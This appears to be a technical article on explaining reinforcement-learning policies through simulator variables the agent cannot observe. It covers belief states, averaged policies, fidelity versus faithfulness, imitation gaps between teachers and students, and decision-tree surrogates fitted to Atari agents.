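# Explaining learned policies in terms of variables the policy cannot perceive

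## What the agent sees and what the analyst sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives some input, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that turns inputs into actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and reading its weights tells a person almost nothing about why the agent acted as it did. Researchers therefore explain policies by describing how the agent behaves, in sentences such as "it moves up when the ball is above it" or "it slows when the floor is slippery".

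Many of these sentences mention a quantity that the agent never receives. Agents usually learn in simulators, where the researcher can read exact values such as the position of the ball and the friction of the floor. The agent may get only a camera image or a few joint angles. An explanation that uses simulator quantities can still be right, since an image of a ball contains information about the ball's position. But it can also name a quantity that the agent has no access to and that is only correlated with what the agent responds to.

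### States, observations and histories

The standard model of an agent with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) took this model from operations research and explained it to the AI field. When the world is in true state *s* and the agent takes action *a*, the agent earns an expected reward R(s, a) and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability T(s, a, s′). The agent then receives an observation *o*, with probability O(s′, a, o), instead of *s′* itself. Different states can produce the same observation, as when two corridors in an office building look alike to a robot.

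A policy that reacts only to the latest observation has to behave identically in every place that looks the same. Memory relaxes this. The history is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ, and within an episode (one run of the task) it is the most that a policy with memory can act on. Anyone who has the history and a correct model of the world can compute the belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible true state:

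bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ)

After each new action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the next belief state:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action. The factor O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely and less to the others. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

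Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look different from it but identical to each other. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three plain cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief assigns probability 0.10 to the first cell, 0.45 to the second and 0.45 to the fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth cell rises to 0.74. The observation was the same after both moves, and only the history differed.

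*Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) describes the belief state as carrying the same information for a decision-maker as the complete history, in fewer dimensions. That equivalence is mathematical, and a trained network may or may not compute anything like a belief state.

### Why analysts work from the simulator's state

An analyst who wants to write "the paddle moves up when the ball is above it" needs a variable called "ball", which the image does not supply. In games for the Atari 2600 console, a common testbed, such variables are far fewer than the pixels in the image. The console has 128 bytes of memory, which must hold the game's complete internal state. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used the source code of 22 games to turn those bytes into 308 named variables,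 such as the location of a ghost or the number of lives left. Six of these describe Pong, while one frame of the game has 33,600 pixels (160 by 210).

Another advantage of the memory, as *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) points out, is that it is Markovian. Its current contents and the next action determine the probabilities of what comes next, while a single screen is not enough to do so. An explanation in terms of memory can therefore treat each moment without referring to the past.

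Differences in computation also encourage analysts to describe a policy as a function of the simulator's true state (a state-based description). *Echo* (2026), on training robots from camera images, contrasts the simulator's state, which takes little computation to read, with images, which may take a lot to render. The deployed policy gets only the images and other sensor readings, but the analyst often has a log of true states before anyone has thought about explanation. A state-based description is therefore the easiest to write, though it may not describe anything the policy does with its own inputs.

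### Three kinds of privileged variable

Roboticists call such quantities privileged. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (He, Wu et al., 2023) defines privileged knowledge as hidden state that a simulator exposes and the real environment does not, such as terrain type, friction or damping. For explanation, a wider definition works better, in which a privileged variable is any quantity that the analyst can read from the simulator or a dataset label but that is not among the policy's inputs. This includes the height of the ball in Pong, because the policy receives pixels rather than a number for the height.

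The ball's height, however, is visible in the current observation. The policy's network can compute it from one frame, so an explanation that mentions it could be true.

Other variables leave evidence only in the history or in training. In *LICORICE* (2024), a model labels game frames, using one frame to label height but two to label the ball's velocity. In *RMA* (2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in a simulator that exposed friction and payload, which the real robot cannot sense. When the robot commands a joint movement, the resulting movement differs from the command in a way that depends on the ground and the load. A second network therefore uses the last half second of states and actions to estimate what the policy needs. The estimate compresses 17 environmental quantities into eight numbers, and Kumar and colleagues require it only to lead to the right action,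 not to be physically correct. Saying that the robot "detects low friction" may therefore attribute more information to the robot's memory than it contains.

A policy can draw on training as well as its observation history for information about things outside its current view. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, used one simulated room in which the objects stood in the same places in every episode. A policy trained there could head for an object behind it that it had not yet seen in that episode, because its weights would already reflect the layout.

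In another of their rooms, the object positions changed at random from episode to episode. Until the agent looks around, its observation, history and weights contain no information about where a particular object is, beyond the general odds. No policy can act on such a variable, which matters when engineers train a "teacher" policy on simulator state and then a "student" to copy it from sensor readings. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that if the teacher relies on a fact the student cannot infer from its observation history, exact imitation may be impossible, and the student needs extra sensors or a response that works either way.

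A variable can move from one of these kinds to another. An object's position becomes visible when the agent turns toward it. Many Atari agents receive four consecutive frames as one observation, so they can perceive the ball's velocity as well as its height. An analyst therefore has to know exactly what the policy receives before classifying a variable.

Good performance also does not show whether a variable belongs in the agent's view or only in the analyst's. He et al. give an upper bound on the value a policy loses by working without privileged information. One term in the bound is small when the history nearly determines the missing variable, but also when the variable adds nothing useful to the history. A robot without an ice sensor can therefore do almost as well as a robot with one, even if it tracks nothing about ice.

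### The icy floor

Suppose a robot with a camera and no ice sensor crosses floors in a simulator. In the simplest version it also has no memory, so it acts on the current image alone. Training penalised skidding, and the policy now commands a lower speed whenever the floor is shiny. Most of the shiny floors in training were icy, but some were dry and polished, and the two look the same on camera. The simulator's log records whether there was ice. An analyst compares that record with the commanded speed, finds that low speed and ice nearly always occur together, and writes, "It slows because the floor is icy."

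Ice is the privileged variable here. Shine is a proxy, a quantity that the policy tracks and that correlates with the variable named in the explanation.

One of the analyst's tools is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to reproduce another policy's actions. It is usually a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. An analyst can understand the tree only if its questions are understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes a method that first converts a game image into a list of characters and objects with their coordinates, so that the tree's questions can refer to them. For the icy floor, a tree with a single question about ice would be enough.

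An importance score measures how much a variable contributes to a model's output. The Shapley value, a common choice borrowed from game theory, is the average change in output when the variable is added to those already included, taken over all the orders in which the variables could be added. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) combines such scores with decision trees and other surrogates for agents that play from images.

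A probe is a small model trained to predict a labelled variable from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If the probe succeeds on new data, the variable is decodable. Guo and colleagues used probes to check whether a network's memory encoded the agent's position, without letting the probes' training alter the network.

An intervention is a change the experimenter makes to the world, the observation or the activations to see whether the agent's action changes. On the icy floor, for example, the experimenter could remove the ice but leave the shine.

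### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how often a surrogate or description predicts the policy's action in a stated set of situations. Faithfulness is whether an explanation names what produces the actions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make this distinction and add a third property, plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The sentence about ice is highly plausible because it is the reason a human driver would give. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation.

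A description that often predicts the wrong action cannot be a complete account of the policy, but accurate predictions do not show that a description is complete. One of the three Ms. Pac-Man agents that Qian and colleagues examined took the same action throughout its recorded games. Any surrogate that always returned this action would have perfect fidelity on those games, whatever variables it contained. Fidelity also depends on the situations in the test set. If it includes hardly any polished floors, the one-question tree about ice scores close to 100 percent.

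Faithfulness is harder to score, because nobody can compare the explanation with the policy's true decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and the region of inputs. This fits the icy floor example, in which the explanation does well on ordinary floors and badly on polished ones.

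### Four claims in one sentence

"It slows because the floor is icy" can make at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Prediction:** ice predicts the action. Where the log shows ice, the robot usually slows.
- **Information:** the agent holds information about ice. A probe can decode ice from its activations.
- **Dependence:** changing the ice would change the action.
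- **Production:** the agent's internal information about ice produces the action.

An analyst can establish prediction from the log alone. Establishing information takes almost no extra work in this example, since a probe can guess "ice" correctly most of the time from activations that register shine, but information is a weak claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that activations can encode information that later computation never uses, including leftovers from earlier processing. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses experiments in which researchers removed a property from language models' activations. High probe accuracy for the property did not reliably mean that removing it made the model perform much worse.

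Testing whether a policy depends on a variable requires changing the world, and the result depends on what else changes. The robot slows if the experimenter freezes a dry, matt floor and the simulator draws the ice as a shiny surface, but not if the experimenter lowers the friction and leaves the image unchanged. Both are experiments on "the ice", so a claim of dependence means little unless the experimenter states what stayed fixed.

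Production is the strongest claim and concerns the inside of the network. The natural test is to edit the activations that carry the information and watch the commanded speed. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields speak of representation, separates carrying information from having a causal role and points out that an internal state can hold goal-relevant information in an easily decodable form and still go unused. Even a successful edit does not show whether the activations represent ice or shine. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the criterion that activations represent a property only if they can also misrepresent it. On a dry polished floor, the activations would be wrong if they represented ice but correct if they represented shine.

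*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) arranges such claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung holds associations, the next holds the effects of interventions, and the top holds counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened on a particular occasion had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Claims about prediction and information belong on the lowest rung, and claims about dependence and production belong on the second. "It slowed just now because the floor was icy" is a counterfactual claim, so a log of a thousand crossings cannot prove it.

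### The same distinctions for language models

A language model's observation is the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its context. The context normally includes earlier turns of the conversation, so the observation and the history are largely the same. The model's action is the text it produces. Apart from the context, the model can draw only on what training left in its weights. Joshi and colleagues write the output as a function of only the input and the parameters.

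Researchers nonetheless explain models in terms of labels that appear explicitly in neither the input nor the weights. A dataset may mark a statement as true, a reply as deceptive, or a prompt as part of a test. These labels are privileged variables, and they fall into the same categories as the simulator's. The language of a text is visible in its tokens. Training on other texts has left ample evidence in the weights that "Paris is the capital of France" is true, although the sentence itself does not show this. If a tester copies a real user's message word for word, the dataset labels the copy "test" and the original "real use", but the model receives identical tokens, so nothing in its activations can distinguish the two.

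## When a description in terms of the true state fits a policy that cannot see it

The icy-floor robot's log shows low speed and ice occurring together, although the robot has no ice sensor. Some information about ice must therefore have reached its motors. In a policy that acts on its history, that information can only have come through the history, so the history limits how well any state-based description can fit.

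### How the state reaches the action

Let S be the true state at some step, or the part of it that the analyst has logged. Let H be the history up to that step and A the action. The policy computes A from H, perhaps adding randomness of its own. For anyone who already knows the history, learning the state as well does not improve a prediction of the action:

P(a | h, s) = π(a | h)

Statisticians say that A is independent of S given H. The mutual information I(S; A) measures, in bits, how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. Since the history is the only link between the two, this amount cannot exceed the information that the history carries about the state:

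I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

The right-hand side is zero for the position of a randomly placed object until the agent looks around, so until then a description that mentions the position predicts the agent's actions no better than one that omits it.

Trained networks rarely keep the whole history. They compress it into a memory Z, a fixed number of activations updated at every step, and the action depends on H only through Z. The limit therefore becomes I(S; A) ≤ I(S; Z), and I(S; Z) may be much lower than I(S; H). In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) rely on the action's dependence on H only through Z in proofs about a method for training policies with such a memory, which they test on a drone that learns to chase another. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*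 (2025) uses the word aliasing for cases where the memory omits some of what the history reveals about the environment. For example, a robot's joint readings might reveal that the floor is slippery, but its memory might not keep them.

The inequality can rule out a variable but cannot confirm that the policy responds to it, because the actions of a robot that responds only to shine can still carry half a bit of information about the ice.

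### The average behind a state-based description

A state-based description gives, for each state s, the probability of each action. The correct probabilities come from adding up over all the histories the agent might have when the state is s:

π̄(a | s) = Σₕ P(h | s) · π(a | h)

The formula follows from the independence above, which lets π(a | h) replace P(a | h, s). *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) reaches the same sum while analysing a training method that gives the true state to a helper network but not to the policy.

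The result, π̄, is an average over histories, and the policy may never behave like that average. If the policy always turns left after one history and always turns right after another, and the two histories are equally likely in state s, then π̄ gives each turn a probability of one half.

No state-based description predicts better than π̄, if the score is the average logarithm of the probability that the description gave to the action taken. This is Gibbs' inequality: on that score, the true probabilities always do best. An analyst who must name a single action for each state should name the most probable one under π̄, and a decision tree over simulator variables approximates that choice. The loss from averaging also has an exact measure:

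I(H; A) = I(S; A) + I(H; A | S)

The left side is the policy's total dependence on its history. The last term is the dependence that remains among situations with the same state, which no state-based description can capture.

The weights P(h | s) deserve a closer look. The joint probability of a history and a state splits into a part that belongs to the policy and a part that belongs to the environment:

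P(h, s) = [π(a₀ | h₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁)] · W(h, s)

W(h, s) combines the starting probabilities, the transitions T and the observation probabilities O, summed over the earlier states consistent with h. The bracket cancels when we compute the belief state P(s | h), because we compare different states for one history and the bracket is the same for all of them. The belief therefore depends only on the environment. The bracket does not cancel when we compute P(h | s), because we compare histories that contain different actions. The weights in π̄ therefore also depend on how the policy behaved earlier.

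In one of Baisero and Amato's test tasks, an agent in a building of four rooms must leave by the good exit, and only the colour of a beacon shows which exit that is. The simulator's state does not record whether the agent has looked at the beacon. Suppose the agent always chooses correctly after seeing the beacon and otherwise guesses between two exits. If it has seen the beacon on 90 percent of its arrivals at a certain junction, π̄ gives the good exit a probability of 0.95 there. If the beacon is moved to a remote corner, so that the agent has seen it on only half of those arrivals, the probability drops to 0.75, although the policy is the same. The probability would also drop in the original building if further training made the agent skip the beacon more often, even if its response to a beacon it had seen stayed the same.

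Baisero and Amato also warn that "the probability of history h in state s" has no meaning until someone specifies the time step, because histories grow longer with every step. An analyst with a finite log can settle this by choosing a weighting, such as counting every logged step equally. With equal weights, π̄(a | s) is the share of logged steps in state s at which the policy took action a. A different weighting may give a different description of the same policy.

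Even a perfect match with π̄ is little evidence of how the policy works. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved under mild conditions that a memoryless policy acting on the averaged probabilities visits each state and takes each action exactly as often as the original, and so earns the same expected reward. Their illustration has one state and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it. Suppose the original policy continues nine times and then stops. Averaged over steps with equal weight, it continues with probability 0.9. The original's episodes all last ten steps. The averaged policy's episodes last ten steps on average, but only about 4 percent last exactly ten, and 10 percent end at the first step. Finding that the averaged description earns the same reward in the simulator therefore doesn't show that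 the original policy works that way.

### The icy floor in numbers

Suppose half the floors are icy. An icy floor shines with probability 0.9 and a dry one with probability 0.1. The robot acts on a single image and slows if and only if it sees shine. Averaging over what it might see gives π̄(slow | ice) = 0.9 and π̄(slow | dry) = 0.1. The description "it slows on ice" therefore has a fidelity of

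0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90

while "it slows on shine" scores 1.00. Ice and speed share 0.53 bits of information, although the robot's rule contains nothing about ice. The failures look like noise. From the log alone, the robot seems to slow at random on a tenth of the dry floors, yet its behaviour contains no randomness.

Now someone takes the robot to a building with polished floors, where a dry floor shines with probability 0.6. Icy floors shine as often as before, and nobody touches the robot's weights. The fidelity of "it slows on ice" falls to

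0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

When an analyst refits the description, slowing is now the more common response on dry floors too, so the best description that names one action per state becomes "it always slows". Its fidelity is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, and the shared information drops to 0.09 bits. Anyone who compared the two descriptions would conclude that the robot had stopped responding to ice, although only the polish had changed.

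| Description | Original floors | Polished floors |
|---|---|---|
| It slows on ice | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| It always slows | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| It slows on shine | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For policies without memory, Müller and Montúfar call π̄ the effective policy in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021). They write it as the policy composed with the observation mechanism, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Polishing the floor, replacing the camera, or changing the lighting would change the observation mechanism but not the policy.

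The figures above also depend on the unit of counting, which is the crossing. If the analyst counts camera frames instead, and a slow crossing takes twice as long as a fast one, slow crossings get double weight and π̄(slow | dry) on the original floors rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

### A robot that remembers slipping

Suppose a second robot also registers whether its foot slips as it steps onto the floor, and remembers it. The foot slips with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.05 on a dry floor, and slipping is independent of shine once the type of floor is known. Back on the original floors, multiplying the probabilities and applying Bayes' rule gives the belief that the floor is icy:

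| Evidence | Probability if icy | Probability if dry | Belief in ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shine and slip | 0.720 | 0.005 | 99.3% |
| Shine, no slip | 0.180 | 0.095 | 65.5% |
| Slip, no shine | 0.080 | 0.045 | 64.0% |
| Neither | 0.020 | 0.855 | 2.3% |

Suppose this robot slows whenever its belief in ice exceeds one half. "It slows on shine" now has a fidelity of 0.94, because it misses the floors where the robot slips without seeing shine. "It slows on ice" scores 0.92, because the robot's evidence is sometimes misleading. "It slows when it believes there is ice" scores 1.00, because it accounts for how the robot combines the two clues. It therefore also predicts the robot's mistakes, such as slowing on a dry floor that shines.

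The description "it slows on shine or a slip" also scores 1.00, so these crossings do not show that the word "believes" adds anything. Longer crossings would distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose the robot sees shine and slips once, then takes several steps without slipping. If the steps are independent and the slip probabilities stay the same at low speed, each step without a slip multiplies the odds of ice by 0.2/0.95. The robot's belief that it is on ice is still 57 percent after three such steps and falls to 22 percent after the fourth. A robot that acts on its belief would then speed up, while one that follows the simpler rule would stay slow.

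The description also has to specify which building's odds the belief uses. On the new building's polished floors, the correct belief when the robot detects shine but doesn't slip is 24 percent. A robot trained on the original floors would still act as if it were 65.5 percent, and slow down. In the new building, the belief description therefore keeps its fidelity of 1.00 if it uses the training odds, but drops to 0.63 if it uses the correct odds for that building.

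An optimal policy needs nothing from the history beyond the belief state, but a trained policy may not be optimal in that sense, so beliefs may not describe it well. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) prove in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent trains on a limited set of game levels, a policy that uses only its belief about the state may get less reward on those levels than one that also recognises the level. In the game CoinRun, the background can reveal the level. A robot trained in a few corridors might likewise learn that the one with green walls is never icy. It could then choose different speeds after two histories that, in the world at large, support the same belief about ice.

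### When the description is exact, and when it fails

A description that names one action per state is exact on a given set of situations if the policy takes the named action in each. This requires the history to determine the part of the state that the description uses, and the policy to act only on that part. The leftover term above, I(H; A | S), is then zero.

A Pong policy that moves the paddle towards the ball's height can meet both conditions, because every frame in which the ball is visible shows its height. Baisero and Amato make a similar point about an influential robot-learning experiment, in which each camera image showed virtually the whole workspace with nothing hidden. The robot could not access the simulator's state, but its images contained nearly the same information.

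The phrase "on a stated set of situations" is important because a description that fits a policy in some situations can fail in others. If every icy floor in a building shone and no dry one did, "it slows on ice" would exactly describe the shine-following robot in that building. The description would become false if the building got a dry, polished floor, because the robot would slow there too.

If two states give the agent the same history but the description assigns them different actions, the description must be wrong about at least one, because the policy has to respond the same way in both. A shiny icy floor and a polished dry one are such a pair for the camera-only robot. An analyst can discover the error by checking what the policy receives, without running it.

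In the opposite case, the agent reaches the same state with different histories and acts differently depending on the history. Baisero and Amato call this history aliasing. Here π̄ is still the best available average, but it loses a distinction that the policy makes. How much this matters depends on the task. In the drone chase, Louette and colleagues compared two helper networks that predict future reward during training. One received only the true state, and the other also received the policy's memory. Drones trained with the second did only marginally better in an arena with a wall that could hide the target.

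Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, define two quantities that measure these conditions. Decodability error is the probability that the most likely state, given the history, is not the true one. Action-prediction error is the probability that the most likely action, given the history, is not the one a state-based policy would choose, so confusing two states doesn't add to it if that policy would choose the same action in both. The paper uses these errors to study how well one policy can copy another, but the errors also limit how faithful a description can be. Among policies that produce the same histories, none can match a description more often than one minus the description's action-prediction error.

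If the robot has only a camera, the cap for "it slows on ice" is 0.90 on the original floors and 0.65 on the polished ones. The shine-following robot already reaches both caps. Remembering a slip raises the cap on the original floors only to 0.92. If a description scored above its cap, the analyst should suspect that the policy receives an input missing from the analyst's list.

Perfect decodability seems rare in realistic tasks. Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the true state from recent images of three simulated walking and running bodies, and errors persisted, especially early in an episode. Some of that error may reflect imperfect training of the predictors, but their theory also gives a reason to expect errors at the start. In a model where each observation has a small probability of being unreliable and the world moves deterministically, the decodability error shrinks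 exponentially as observations accumulate. If the world moves randomly, old observations become less informative and the error may never shrink. A state-based description can therefore fit badly in the first steps of an episode and well later on, and a single fidelity score would not show the difference.

### The same average in reverse

Engineers meet this average when they train a student policy to copy a teacher that sees the simulator's state. A description expresses in terms of the state what a policy does with its history. The student has to reproduce from its history what the teacher does with the state. Its best imitation is again an average:

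π_student(a | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) · π_teacher(a | s)

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls this policy averaging, and the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. Its proof groups the training examples by what the student observes. Within a group, the student can give only one set of action probabilities. Gibbs' inequality again shows that the usual training loss is lowest when those probabilities equal the teacher's average over the group.

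They illustrate the gap with a row of cells numbered from −N to N. The agent starts in the middle, and the goal is at one end, chosen at random. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student remembers its moves but sees only i cells in each direction. Until an end comes into view, the two possible goals are equally likely, so averaging the teacher's actions gives left and right equal probability. The student therefore wanders at random until it sees an end, then heads for the goal. It would do better to pick a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn back if the goal is not there. The teacher never demonstrates this search because it already knows where the goal is.

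The number of steps grows quickly with the length of the row. The teacher needs N steps. Picking a direction takes 2N − i steps on average, and the imitator takes (N − i)² + N. For N = 20 and i = 1, these come to 20, 39 and 381 steps.

The result depends on who generated the training data. The belief P(s | h) was independent of the policy only because whoever chose the actions in h had no information beyond h. This fails when the data come from the teacher's own runs, because the teacher's moves depend on the true state and so carry information about it. In the row of cells, a single step to the right shows that the goal is on the right. A student that simply copied those runs would learn to repeat its previous move, and would then treat its own random first step as evidence of where the goal is. Song and colleagues call this problem latching. One remedy is to let the student act during training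 and have the teacher label the situations it reaches.

That remedy does not close the gap, and imitating the teacher's average advice can be dangerous. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, trained a student to cross a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice that only the teacher could see. The student lost 2 points for each move and 100 for hitting the weak ice, and gained 20 for reaching the goal. The teacher crossed by steering around the patch. Averaged over the patch's possible locations, its advice was to go straight across, and the student scored −26.6 on average, whereas walking around the lake would have scored 4.

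*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent facing two doors, with gold behind one and a tiger behind the other. The expert knows where the gold is and goes straight to it. To an imitator that doesn't know, the expert seems to choose at random, so the imitator chooses at random too. An analyst makes the same mistake in the other direction when they dismiss the shine-following robot's behaviour on dry floors as noise. In both cases, the behaviour looks random because the observer lacks the information behind it.

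Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state a condition that is sufficient for the gap to be zero:

aᵀ ⊥ oᵀ | oˢ

The superscripts mark the teacher and the student, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Once the student's observation is known, the rest of what the teacher observes must make no difference to the teacher's action. The condition for an exact state-based description, A ⊥ H | S, has the same form with the roles exchanged. Once the state is known, the rest of the history must make no difference to the policy's action. Mammadov and colleagues' condition fails when two states look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them. If such states occur with positive probability, training cannot bring the imitation error to zero.

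In one of Mammadov and colleagues' tasks, an agent starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and must reach one of the four corners, but only the teacher knows which one. The teacher always succeeded, while a student that copied its recorded actions succeeded 24 percent of the time, about as often as if it had picked a corner at random. A student trained directly on the reward, without a teacher, succeeded every time. When the students in all their tasks were given the same information as the teachers, ordinary imitation matched or approached the teachers' results. This suggests that the missing information, rather than weak training, caused the failures. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a maze. Imitation worked when the expert and student both saw everything or both saw only their surroundings, but failed when only the expert saw the goal.

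Mammadov and colleagues' own method closes the gap by making the teacher act on an internal representation that the student can also compute. With this method, the teacher and student both succeeded every time on the grid. A probe recovered the agent's coordinates perfectly from the teacher's representation, but it identified the target corner only 25.4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

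The teacher can also keep its private information if it relies on that information less. Song and colleagues trained teachers for simulated walking with varying amounts of random noise in their motors, then trained students with a fixed, moderate amount. The best teachers had trained with more noise than their students. Song and colleagues estimated that the actions of some of these teachers trained with more noise were easier to predict from the student's observations. Their students earned substantially more reward with a humanoid body and modestly more with a dog's.

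## Decision trees and importance scores written over simulator state

A decision tree over simulator variables approximates the averaged policy π̄, which gives the probability of each action in each true state. Anyone with a simulator log and standard software can fit one. But when two variables nearly always move together, a tree can use either with almost the same fidelity, and it may split on the one the agent ignores. The best-documented case is Pong, where a tree used the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Importance scores have a similar problem.

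### Fitting a tree to a policy

Suppose an agent plays Pong from images and an analyst wants to describe it in terms of object positions. The analyst runs the agent and records the frame, the simulator's variables and the agent's action at every step. Each step becomes a training example, with the variables as features and the action as the label. A tree-growing algorithm then searches for the yes-or-no question about one variable, such as "is the ball above pixel row 90?", that best separates the actions. It splits the examples by their answers and repeats the search within each group until the tree reaches a size limit.

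The examples cover only situations that the agent brought about. If the tree itself plays, an early mistake can lead to situations the agent never met, where the tree has no examples to go by. DAgger, a method from 2010, addresses this by letting the tree play and recording what the agent would have done. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, set the procedure out as a loop:

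1. The agent plays, and the analyst records each state together with the agent's action.
2. The analyst fits a tree to all the examples collected so far.
3. The tree plays, and for each state it reaches the analyst records the action that the agent would have taken.
4. The analyst adds these examples to the others and returns to step 2.

If the agent plays from images, the simulator must render a frame for every state in step 3. If the agent also has memory, it must receive the whole sequence of frames from the tree's play.

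VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, adds a weight to each example:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the future reward expected after action a in state s, and V(s) is the future reward expected if the agent acts as usual. While the ball is far away, every action leads to about the same result, so the weight is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, a wrong action loses a point, so the weight is large.

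VIPER was designed to produce trees whose behaviour software could verify formally, and such a tree has to play well. When the tree serves as an explanation, the weights are a drawback because they let it differ from the agent in many low-stakes states at almost no penalty. The analyst should therefore also count disagreements without the weights. Weighting may make little difference in practice. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which turns such trees into short Python programs. On Atari Pong, its weighted and unweighted loops produced trees that played about equally well.

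The last step is to measure fidelity on games not used for fitting. Fidelity depends on the situations sampled, so the analyst should say whether the agent or the tree was playing in those games.

### Where the variables get their names

An interface called AtariARI provides the Atari variables that Anand and colleagues named. OCAtari, released in 2024, also reads the console's memory but returns a list of the objects on the screen. Each entry gives the object's category and position, and can include its size and colour.

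A newer approach is to rewrite the games. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games as ordinary code in which every variable has a name. Its object list contains only what the screen shows and omits internal quantities, such as the counters that determine when an enemy reappears. The list therefore separates variables that an agent could see in the frame from those it could not.

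An explanation can only use variables on the list of state variables. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, an extraction method may treat the maze walls as background and omit them. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, a tree cannot refer to the oxygen level if the list omits the oxygen bar. The ladders in *Kangaroo* never move, so the game does not store their positions in memory. An agent that plays from images can respond to any of these features, and a tree built without them will link the agent's behaviour to other variables on the list.

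Analysts also add variables. A standard tree tests one number at a time, but Pong depends on whether the ball is above or below the agent's paddle, which is a difference between two numbers. INTERPRETER therefore adds the difference between every pair of variables. Kohler and colleagues found that without these differences, no tree came close to its teacher's score on the Atari games, even with many nodes. But the differences also give the tree more near-duplicates to choose from. For example, "ball minus own paddle" and "opponent's paddle minus own paddle" take almost the same value whenever the opponent stays level with the ball.

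### How closely trees match Atari agents

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) fitted decision trees to Rainbow, an agent that plays from images, in 13 games. They took their variables from the frame instead of the console's memory, so every position the trees use is visible to the agent. Their algorithm treats the most common colour as background, groups touching pixels of the same colour into sprites, and records each sprite's position and velocity. They also proved that converting a frame into sprites loses no information.

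They trained each tree on 25 games, which began with 0 to 24 idle steps, and tested it on five more that began with 25 to 29. They then repeated the experiment with "sticky" actions, where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of using the agent's choice. The figures below show how often the tree's action matched the agent's in the test games.

| Game | Ordinary actions | Sticky actions |
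|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | 99.9% | 85.5% |
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65.3% |
| Seaquest | 99.0% | 72.6% |
| Pong | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Boxing | 58.0% | 76.2% |

The large drops in *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest* suggest that the first column overstates the trees' accuracy. Without sticky actions, Atari games have little randomness, so a test game may largely repeat a training game. The percentages would also be easier to interpret alongside a simple baseline, such as the score for always guessing the agent's most common action.

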